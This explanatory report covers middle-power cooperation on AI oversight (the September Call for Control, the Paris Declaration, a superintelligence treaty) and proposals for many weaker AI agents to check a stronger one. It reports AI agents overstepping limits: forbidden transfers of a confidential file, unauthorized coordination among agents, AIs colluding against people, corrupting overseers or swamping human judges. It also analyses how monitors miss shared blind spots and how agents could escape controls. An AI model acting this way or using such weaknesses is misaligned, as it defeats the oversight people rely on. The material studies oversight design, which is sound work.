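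The statement makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they release a model and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

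Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The signatories took on almost no obligations. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports, the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. Shared reports would help countries notice abuses, and agreed thresholds would help them decide when to act. But the statement does not specify who would pay for enforcement or what would happen to a country that ignored it.

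The organizers deliberately did not ask for a pause or a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 Countries Call for International Oversight of AI under Human Control* (2026), a report in Greek. Stubb hoped that the United States and China would eventually join. On the pace of development, the governments asked for less than some of the companies they wanted to restrain, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for it to slow earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

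The civil rights group AlgorithmWatch thought the approach too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wanted governments to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. Germany and the other EU members that signed could do some of this without anyone else's consent, though they would have to face the American response.

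The absence of several major countries limits what the group could do, even if its members wanted to apply pressure together. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. South Korea did not sign either. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but without Japan and South Korea the group lacks much of the world's supply of chip materials and memory.

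### Britain stays out, then signs in Paris

Britain had more to lose than most signatories because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, often received American models before release. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that Darren Jones, a former minister who wanted Britain to sign, said this access was partly why the government preferred to stay aligned with Washington. *Trump Has Already Disrupted Burnham's AI Plans* (2026), an Armenian-language article from mitk.am, cites a person familiar with the government's thinking who said it also feared that signing formal agreements might alienate the White House. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented Britain as an honest broker and promised to make AI central to its presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

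Britain's position was much like that of the favored responder in Cason and Mui's experiments, who does best by leaving the others to resist. But it was already losing some of its favored treatment. In the same week, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to protect its own systems first. enikos.gr's *The White House Asked OpenAI and Anthropic Not to Share Their New AI Models with the United Kingdom*, a Greek retelling of the report, adds that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, although it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

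On November 9, Britain did sign a second statement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). An earlier version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), listed six states. The later version added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine. Only five of the nine had signed in September.

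| | Call for Control, September | Paris Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| States | 20, plus the European Commission | 9 |
| Companies | None | 9, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Testing | Mandatory before release | Independent evaluation, under standards that national authorities set or recognize |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious ones | Shared reports, common categories and early warnings |
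| New international body | Explore one that could set standards and enable verification | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |

The Paris text was probably easier for Britain to sign because it does not propose a new institution with verification powers and because leading American companies had accepted it. It is also more concrete in some ways. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

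But the declaration has no penalties, and the US government, Google and Meta did not sign it. A company's promise to cooperate with foreign evaluators is worth little if its own government can tell it to keep a model in the country, as the British institute had just discovered.

### Three different aims

Calls for middle powers to cooperate often conflate three aims: keeping access to the leaders' models, building shared capability, and restraining the leaders' development. A country can pursue any one of them without the others, and success at one can make another harder to achieve.

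| Aim | What middle powers can use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep access | Chip-making equipment, memory chips, energy and sites for data centers | Dependence on the leaders, and lost exports if a threat has to be carried out |
| Build shared capability | Public purchasing, industrial data, skilled people, energy | Several hundred billion dollars |
| Restrain development | Access to their markets, and the same supplies | Retaliation, and possibly the loss of access |

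#### Access

How much access matters depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), sorts possible futures by the speed of progress and the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and the motive to restrict its best models. A middle power's best protection may then be to supply something that American companies cannot easily replace.

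Europe, Japan and South Korea already supply the American AI industry with lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. But a country that stopped these exports would ruin some of its own best companies. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls such a step "economically suicidal", though he thinks desperate governments might take it. The threat to stop exports is therefore least credible as a response to small restrictions on access to American AI, and most credible as a response to a cutoff so damaging that the country has little left to lose. Even Brookings, which wants a coalition, advises against using these supplies as a weapon because this would invite a confrontation.

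Countries can also bargain for access separately. The United Arab Emirates became the first international partner in Stargate, an American data center project, which Chatham House describes as alignment from a position of strength. The research group Forethought suggests building factories, robots and other industries that powerful AI would need. It also mentions the stranger option of holding the United States to a deal by putting American data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. The data centers would serve as security, like the deposits that coalition members can hand over, but the stronger side would provide them.

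A country that wins access this way has little reason to risk it for others. The Netherlands might use its lithography machines as leverage to protect its own access to models, but this would not help Kenya unless the Netherlands agreed to use that leverage on Kenya's behalf.

#### Shared capability

Brookings proposes that Japan, South Korea and Europe start with robotics and industry, where American platforms are less entrenched than in offices. In Japan, 44 companies and organizations have already invested in Noetra, a project developing models for machines in factories, transport and health care. Coalition members would share the work that needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, and build their own products on top.

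The plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Brookings suggests closing part of the gap through public purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so committing 1 percent of that to the coalition's products would generate €20 billion in annual sales, twice the public money on offer for the data centers.

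Brookings also proposes rules against free riding and desertion. Members would have access to shared computers and models only while they contributed and kept their markets open to one another. Large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could dominate or block them. Members could work with American or Chinese companies, but could not divert shared assets to them.

Europe built Airbus into a global aircraft maker, with binding orders from its first customers and one company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, an attempt to create a European cloud, had diffuse leadership, little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver, and it produced no rival to the American providers. Most AI agreements among middle powers in 2026 look more like Gaia-X.

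Two further problems would remain even with good management. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still restrict its computing power. Near-frontier Chinese models are also very cheap, which weakens the case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. This is partly why Brookings wants the coalition to concentrate on hospitals, power grids and other places where buyers care who controls the system. Leicht and Ball would put the effort into adoption. Their approach costs less and does not need a coalition, but a country that builds its economy around American models has more to lose if access ends.

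#### Restraint

Laws on market access are the mildest way to influence AI development abroad. A company that wants European customers may change how it trains a model to meet European rules, and because making a separate product is expensive, the change can end up applying everywhere. Leicht argues that this approach worked best when only specialists paid attention. Now that AI is a matter of national prestige, he expects developers to ask the US government for help whenever a rule becomes burdensome, and European governments to back down for fear of retaliation. He points to repeated delays in enforcing the EU's AI Act.

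Leicht also thinks such efforts backfire, because they let American opponents dismiss safety rules as a foreign imposition and make safety advocates in middle powers look indifferent to their own countries' interests. He would rather these advocates worked on defenses against misuse and on protecting workers and public finances. The response to the September statement partly supports him. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that President Trump, unlike even China's leader, Xi Jinping, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". But American companies accepted at least voluntary commitments in Paris, so foreign governments have some influence over developers even though they don't control US policy.

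### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most ambitious plan for restraint is a 2025 proposal by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, from the AI safety organizations Conjecture and ControlAI. They want middle powers to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Otherwise, they argue, a country with no influence over the race to build it has to ally with a superpower, hope the superpower keeps its AI under control, and hope it still respects its ally afterwards.

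MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) had proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Amadori and his coauthors ask how others could push the superpowers into a similar system of verification if neither wants to join at first. Their agreement would work as follows:

1. It takes effect once its members have at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population.
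2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.
3. The treaty defines which kinds of AI research are forbidden and sets a response to each breach in advance. Penalties rise from stricter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right to self-defense.

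The thresholds solve the problem of going first, much like a pledge to resist that binds only when enough others have signed. Fixed responses let all members act at once, so a superpower cannot easily single one out for retaliation. According to the proposal, each new member would also increase the disadvantages of staying outside, which would encourage others to join. Eventually one superpower might join to put pressure on the other.

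The population threshold is harder to reach. The 20 countries that signed the September statement have roughly 15 percent of world output but only about 6 percent of the world's people. The treaty would need India or several other populous countries, and their governments may care more about catching up than about stopping the leaders.

Members would also have to give up a great deal before the treaty achieved anything. By restricting American AI services, they would impose on themselves part of what alarmed them in June. Leicht praises the proposal for its honesty about what restraint would take, but says it provides no way to back out and offers "great rewards for defection". The United States could offer one member after another better access, lower tariffs or military protection. The proposers have conceded that their first version did not address this. They suggest very heavy penalties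 for members that defect, but doubt these would be enough unless governments believed that superintelligence threatened their own survival.

Timing is another weakness. A superpower that expected superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous economic losses for the chance of a permanent advantage. Economic pressure would therefore work best early, when few governments are frightened enough to apply it. Later, the treaty would depend more on threats of force, which few middle powers could credibly make against the United States or China.

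### Separate deals and a common pact

The United States can divide these countries by giving individual governments access to an existing model. This costs little compared with a bribe of money or land, and the United States can withdraw the access if a government later joins a coalition against it. Brookings expects that even a friendly middle-power project could also lead Washington to put conditions on chip exports, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or raise doubts about security cooperation. Brookings recommends stockpiles, several suppliers and software that can move between clouds, so that members could withstand such pressure for longer.

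Deals between middle powers can make them less dependent on AI developers' claims about their own models. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will share information on AI security, work on common standards and explore joint evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). On November 12, Britain and Norway agreed to explore cooperation on testing, computing power and defense, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If such partners can evaluate models together, they can check developers' claims themselves, though they still need developers to give them access.

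Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) acknowledges that the September statement is "just a call to action", but says it may be a sign that middle powers are creating the tools and networks they need. It argues that Britain should lead the coordination. Burnham plans to seek an international pact on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *"Coalition of the Willing" for AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting from December 2026. He expects to start with private talks, and few people know what form the pact would take.

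Politico judged that the pact would need approval from both the United States and China. This would give each a veto, like the one the United States used to empty the WTO's Appellate Body. One person familiar with the British discussions favored something closer to a coalition of the willing. Such a group could start without the two superpowers, but its rules would not bind the governments that control access to nearly all the leading models.

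## Proposals to hold a stronger AI in check with many weaker agents

Some writers on AI want AI systems to restrain each other. They expect the strongest systems to become too fast and complicated for people to follow, while other AI systems might still keep up. If one system became much more capable than the rest, many weaker ones could watch it, report its abuses and cut off its money and computing power. Most of these proposals have not been put into practice.

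### Rivals, constitutions and markets

The science fiction writer David Brin proposed one version in WIRED in 2023, in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He argued that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is making them compete and hold each other accountable, as opposing lawyers and rival companies do. He would therefore divide AI into separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered name and keep a core part of itself, a "Soul Kernel", in a particular piece of hardware. AIs would earn memory or computing power by exposing each other's misconduct. Anyone could check whether a system had a valid kernel and refuse to do business with it if it didn't. *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2026) adds that the AIs should be of many different types.

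*Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies new technologies, proposes balancing power among many specialized AIs, none of them large compared with the rest. Its model is the US Constitution, which gave officials only the power their jobs required and set institutions against each other, making government slower but tyranny less likely.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead propose restraining the weaker agents as a group. They think that AI able to do everything people can do may first appear as a network of narrower agents that hire each other. They would run this network as a market with four layers of protection: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. By the same reasoning, a coalition of AIs strong enough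 to check a dominant one could become the next dominant agent.

In a longer theoretical paper from January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the governance graph, the system of published rules and automatic penalties that they tested on simulated firms. They argue that nobody can reliably verify an AI's inner goals, so overseers should make misconduct unprofitable whatever those goals are. *AgentCity* (2026) divides power among three branches. Agents make the rules for their daily work, software carries out those rules, and people judge what went wrong.

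| Proposal | Who detects a breach | Who decides | What the offender can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED (Brin) | Rival AIs, for a reward | Left open | Customers, and the computer that hosts its kernel |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Automated monitors and human overseers | AI judges and human overseers | Its deposit, its credentials and its place in the market |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | A monitoring program | Published rules, which a second program applies | Income, and some or all of its freedom to act |
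| *AgentCity* | Software | People, with an automatic freeze if they do nothing | Future work, and the ability to continue |

### Detecting a breach

The rival AIs in Brin's proposal would not need a list of offenses in advance, because they could denounce anything people might object to. But an AI that earns computing power by denouncing others also has a reason to make false accusations, unlike a program that applies fixed rules.

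The proposals also differ on secrecy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues would publish every rule, so that agents know what will happen if they break one. Tomašev and colleagues would hide some of the triggers, as auditors do, because agents would otherwise stay just below the threshold. Hidden triggers are harder to evade, but an agent cannot easily contest a rule it has never seen. Hidden triggers also would not help separate members act together the way a shared written rule can.

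An enforcer also needs accurate records. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested this with a language model that had to get work done on a confidential file. A specialist at another organization could do the work best, but the model was not allowed to send the file there without approval or an authorized removal of its sensitive content. An enforcement program blocked forbidden transfers. One version read the file's current permission label, and the other checked the original permission and any authorized changes to it.

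In 96 of the 384 runs with each program, ordinary edits to the file could switch its label to "allowed". In these runs, the program that trusted the label let 22 forbidden transfers through, and the other let none through. DeepSeek V3.2 made 18 of the 22. The better program blocked at least one attempt in 51 runs, and in 44 of those the model still finished the task legitimately.

A detailed written rule with no enforcement also prevented every violation. In the simulated market, a written ban hardly reduced collusion, but here the model had little to gain by disobeying, because using the outside specialist was worth 10 points without approval and 9 with it. The experiment had only one model making decisions, so it tests an enforcer's records but not a coalition.

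### Deciding and cutting off access

Once a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether it is right. For work too complicated for a simple program to assess, Tomašev and colleagues suggest AI judges supplied by independent bodies. They also want "circuit breakers", like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, which would trip if transactions suddenly rose or a group of agents took over a large share of the computing power. The market could then charge those agents more, slow them down or, in the worst case, pause all nonessential activity.

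In *AgentCity*, software freezes a suspect agent's work if the human judges fail to act. An offender would therefore gain nothing by leaving the court without judges, the way the United States left the WTO's Appellate Body. But an agent that could trigger a false alarm and then delay the judges could keep a rival's work frozen.

The number of checkers that must agree also matters. Suppose five checkers make mistakes independently, and each misses 20 percent of real breaches and wrongly accuses 5 percent of innocent agents.

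| Rule for stopping an agent | Breaches that go unstopped | Innocent agents stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One accusation is enough | 0.03% | 22.6% |
| Three of the five must agree | 5.8% | 0.1% |

One accusation could be enough to pause an agent briefly, and anything more serious could require three. This would work well if agents could resume quickly after a false alarm, and Tomašev and colleagues ask for procedures that allow this.

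### Binding the members

In the game of five against one, members could make their threats credible by handing over deposits, but they had to trust whoever held the money. Tomašev and colleagues would hold deposits in a smart contract, a program that releases money under fixed conditions. An agent would pay a deposit before taking on risky work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the program would pay the deposit to the victim or an insurance pool.

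This removes the treasurer who might steal the money, but the program still relies on the overseer to report whether there was a breach. An agent that corrupts the overseer can keep its own deposit and take away another agent's. Like the fines in the simulated market, the deposit also has to be large enough to deter a breach. But no deposit could deter a breach that let an agent take over the enforcement system.

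Overseers could also revoke an agent's credentials so that nobody in the market would deal with it, much like expulsion from a merchant guild. This works only if the agent needs the market and cannot find partners outside it. Such partners might profit from ignoring the ban, as some medieval merchants did.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues prove that no agent gains by breaking the rules alone if the penalty exceeds the most any agent could gain by doing so. The proof assumes that the monitor catches every breach, and it does not cover agents that break the rules together. For example, a penalty of 12 deters an agent that could gain 10 by acting alone. But if three agents could gain 60 by acting together, they would lose 12 each in penalties and still come out 24 ahead.

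The same gap weakens the paper's argument that institutions are easier to check than agents. To make sure that no two of 100 agents would behave badly together, an overseer would have to examine 4,950 pairs. The paper argues that an overseer could instead verify the rules once and then keep track of the 100 agents. But the overseer would still have to know how much groups of agents could gain by acting together, or the penalties might be too low.

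### Appointing the enforcer

Whoever runs the monitors, judges and deposits has more power than any ordinary member. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the network of AIs itself, could take control of these mechanisms and use them against others. They want the enforcers to be accountable and incorruptible but do not explain how to make them so.

*AgentCity* reserves the most sensitive choices for people, who set the minimum deposits, the number of participants a decision needs and the conditions for a freeze. Agents set budgets and deadlines. The agents therefore cannot weaken the rules that apply to them, though they could still try to influence the people who set those rules.

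Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes making an enforcer's authority depend on its record. He runs MoltJournal, an experimental scientific journal for AI research agents, where reviewers and editors have power because they determine which findings others rely on. Under his proposal, agents would earn editorial authority through good decisions and lose it through bad ones. He warns that this could concentrate power among established agents, since the current judges help decide what counts as a good decision.

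### Newcomers and appeals

A coalition cannot simply give each agent one vote, because a dominant agent could create a thousand copies of itself and outvote everyone. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a permanent identity linked to a verified legal owner. The coalition could then assign votes and penalties to owners. Newcomers would also need safety certificates and perhaps insurance. Brin would admit weaker systems without a kernel if a stronger system vouched for them.

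Törnberg would also make members contribute. Under his "evaluate-to-publish" rule, the operators of research agents earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. Operators could cheat by writing many careless reviews, so other members may have to review the reviews. He acknowledges that such a system could keep newcomers out. Like the merchant guilds, a group of AIs might use strict entry rules to protect its members' income.

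An agent that loses its deposit or credentials needs a way to contest the decision. Brin declines to design a court for beings more intelligent than himself, but Törnberg wants a record of each decision and its reasons, with appeals to someone independent of the original judge. If the appeal judge runs on the same model as the first judge, it may repeat the mistake. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) that researchers should test whether sanctions are understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, as well as whether they increase cooperation.

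### What software makes easier and harder

Software solves some problems that human coalitions have struggled with. A merchant guild had to wait for news of an abuse, while a computer system can log every transaction and freeze an account immediately. Agents that can read each other's code may also be able to verify each other's promises. The Foresight Institute gives the example of an agent whose code both sides can inspect beforehand, and which sends its owner's work as soon as the other side's arrives.

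Designers can also control what each agent knows. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system that gives checking agents different information from the others and enforces this with access controls rather than relying on the agents to follow instructions. This separation is harder to enforce in a human company, where an auditor can talk informally with the person being audited.

Rules are also easier to test on AI agents than on historical coalitions. Nobody can rerun the Hanse's boycott of Bruges with the threat of expulsion removed, but Törnberg proposes giving identical groups of AI agents the same tasks under different rules. He would measure separately what each group achieved and whether it stayed within the limits people had set, because a rule that improved one could make the other worse.

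Other parts of enforcement become harder with AI agents. Expulsion and a bad reputation are weaker penalties when an operator can bring back a punished agent under a new name. Many people obey rules partly because they would feel ashamed to break them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues assume that AIs may have no such feelings, so their system depends entirely on formal penalties. Human judges may not keep up with the number of decisions, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate them.

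It is also hard to isolate the agents without making them useless. A market of AI agents is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but agents could use each connection to that world to escape the market's controls.

### Checkers that make the same mistake

Many of these proposals assume that several checkers are safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether they make the same mistakes. For example, five checkers that each miss a breach 20 percent of the time will all miss it about 0.03 percent of the time if their errors are independent. If they are copies of one model, they may all miss it 20 percent of the time, which makes them no safer than a single checker.

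Real checkers would probably share some blind spots but not all. Suppose 5 percent of breaches are of a kind that fools every available model, and that the checkers' other mistakes are independent. If each checker still misses 20 percent of breaches overall, about 5 percent will get past all five, more than 150 times as many as if their mistakes were fully independent. Adding another hundred checkers would barely help. A dominant agent that discovered the shared blind spot could exploit it every time, so the checkers' average miss rate would no longer be a useful measure of the risk.

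Tomašev and colleagues similarly assume that the failures of their four layers are largely uncorrelated, which would make the layers robust together. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. Each reviewer would record a judgment before seeing the others', and the institution would record which model each one used. This should help, but models from different companies may still have learned the same errors from similar training data. The best way to find out whether they have is to give the reviewers known breaches and count how often they all miss the same one.

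### An agent that keeps growing

Even a coalition that catches every breach may be too weak to act. Suppose ten agents each have a constant strength of 1, while another starts at 1 and doubles every month. If strengths add, the ten together have a strength of 10. The growing agent reaches 8 after three months and 16 after four, so the coalition has less than four months to restrain it.

Adding members to the coalition gains little time. A hundred fixed agents would fall behind in the seventh month, and so would the original ten if the square law from the models of early human alliances applied. Faster growth among the members helps more. If each of the ten grew by half every month, they would stay ahead for eight months.

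The combined abilities of many weaker agents may not match those of a stronger one. Ten average chess players working together do not play as well as a champion, and ten mediocre programmers may never find the flaw that one brilliant attacker uses. But a coalition weaker than its target can still win if it controls something the target needs, such as electricity or chips.

Tomašev and colleagues propose isolating an agent and limiting its resources when it shows signs of rapid growth, even if it has broken no other rule. These signs include a sudden jump in success on difficult tasks and the speed at which the agent creates new agents. In the illustration, an alarm set at a strength of 4 would sound after two months, when the coalition was still more than twice as strong as the agent. If the members then took six weeks to decide what to do, the agent would have a strength of about 11 by the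 time they acted.

Rapid growth can also make a coalition dangerous. *Welcome New Players* warns that anyone who expects a rival will soon be able to take over the world has a reason to attack first, even if the fear is mistaken. Members would therefore need a way to limit an agent's growth without appearing to try to destroy it.

It would be easier to keep the strongest systems roughly equal from the start, as Brin wants. *Could a company overpower nations* considers keeping several AI companies at the same level so none can gain too much power, but notes that this conflicts with efforts to prevent AI itself from taking over. A company with close rivals, for example, has less freedom to slow down and make its systems safe.

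### Would the AIs cooperate with people or with each other?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a balance of power among advanced AIs would not protect people. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. They might be able to examine each other's code and verify promises, while humans could not follow the AIs' reasoning or prove their own intentions. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that the AIs might build a single successor to pursue all their goals.

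Their argument also applies to Brin's rewards. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares the situation to a few children trying to govern a city of sociopaths. The children pay informers from a chest of treasure, which works until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. Likewise, an AI could earn computing power by reporting another AI's misconduct, but it might gain more by siding with the AI it is supposed to check and taking all the computing power.

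Brin expects advanced AIs to see that a competitive society made their existence possible and to want to preserve that society. He also suggests that they might conclude from the apparently empty universe that civilizations under a single ruler tend to stagnate. Both ideas are speculative. Even if the AIs did value competition, they could compete among themselves without including people.

The engineer Eric Drexler has offered more practical replies, which the blogger Peter McCluskey summarizes in Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022):

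1. Ask several different systems for competing answers.
2. Have different critics examine the answers, since a single honest critic can expose a deception.
3. Give the systems opposing objectives.
4. Use fixed copies that remember nothing from earlier tasks.
5. Tell each system only what it needs to know for its task.

The coding agents stopped forming coalitions when they had no memory, which gives the fourth measure some support. The institution could keep a record of past abuses for agents that forget them. McCluskey thinks the costs are acceptable but doubts that ordinary developers will choose to take them on. He gives Drexler's approach a 50 percent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution.

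It is also uncertain how soon AIs will be able to cooperate as well as Yudkowsky expects. If this ability improves gradually and differs between systems, checks among AIs could work for some time before failing. Language models have often coordinated badly in games, but agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work separately did coordinate. Törnberg cites their unauthorized activities as a reason to study groups of AIs as well as individual ones.

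### Who represents people?

These proposals rely on AIs to restrain each other for humanity's benefit, but coalitions normally protect their own members. McCluskey compares people's future position to the position of cats, which have been very successful at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care. But humans also cooperate to have cats spayed without giving them a say.

Humans could build many AIs that each approximate human values, with different random mistakes. If the AIs had equal bargaining power, their mistakes might cancel out when they reached a compromise. McCluskey considers it wildly optimistic to expect the mistakes to be mostly independent, and somewhat optimistic to expect equal power.

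Others would reserve certain decisions for people. Törnberg wants humans to set the goals and acceptable risks, agents to decide how to pursue those goals, and the people in charge to answer to everyone affected. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people should have a say in the values built into AI institutions for as long as they bear the consequences. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI, people, states and companies as four powers to balance against each other, and would let communities refuse to have AI deployed in their area. These rights give people a formal role, but a right to refuse does little to constrain an AI that can ignore it.

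Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. They argue that under current law, people and advanced AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would do better at peace. With these rights, people and AIs could make bargains that a court would enforce, and an AI that attacked people would risk losing its property and trading partners.

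The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues object to relying on bargains with advanced AI because negotiation needs a balance of power. An AI that kept growing stronger might accept a contract while it needed human workers, power stations and courts, then break it once it could replace them. Legal rights could still help while humans and the AI depended on each other. To make that period last, people would have to keep control of something the AI needed and could not soon build for itself.
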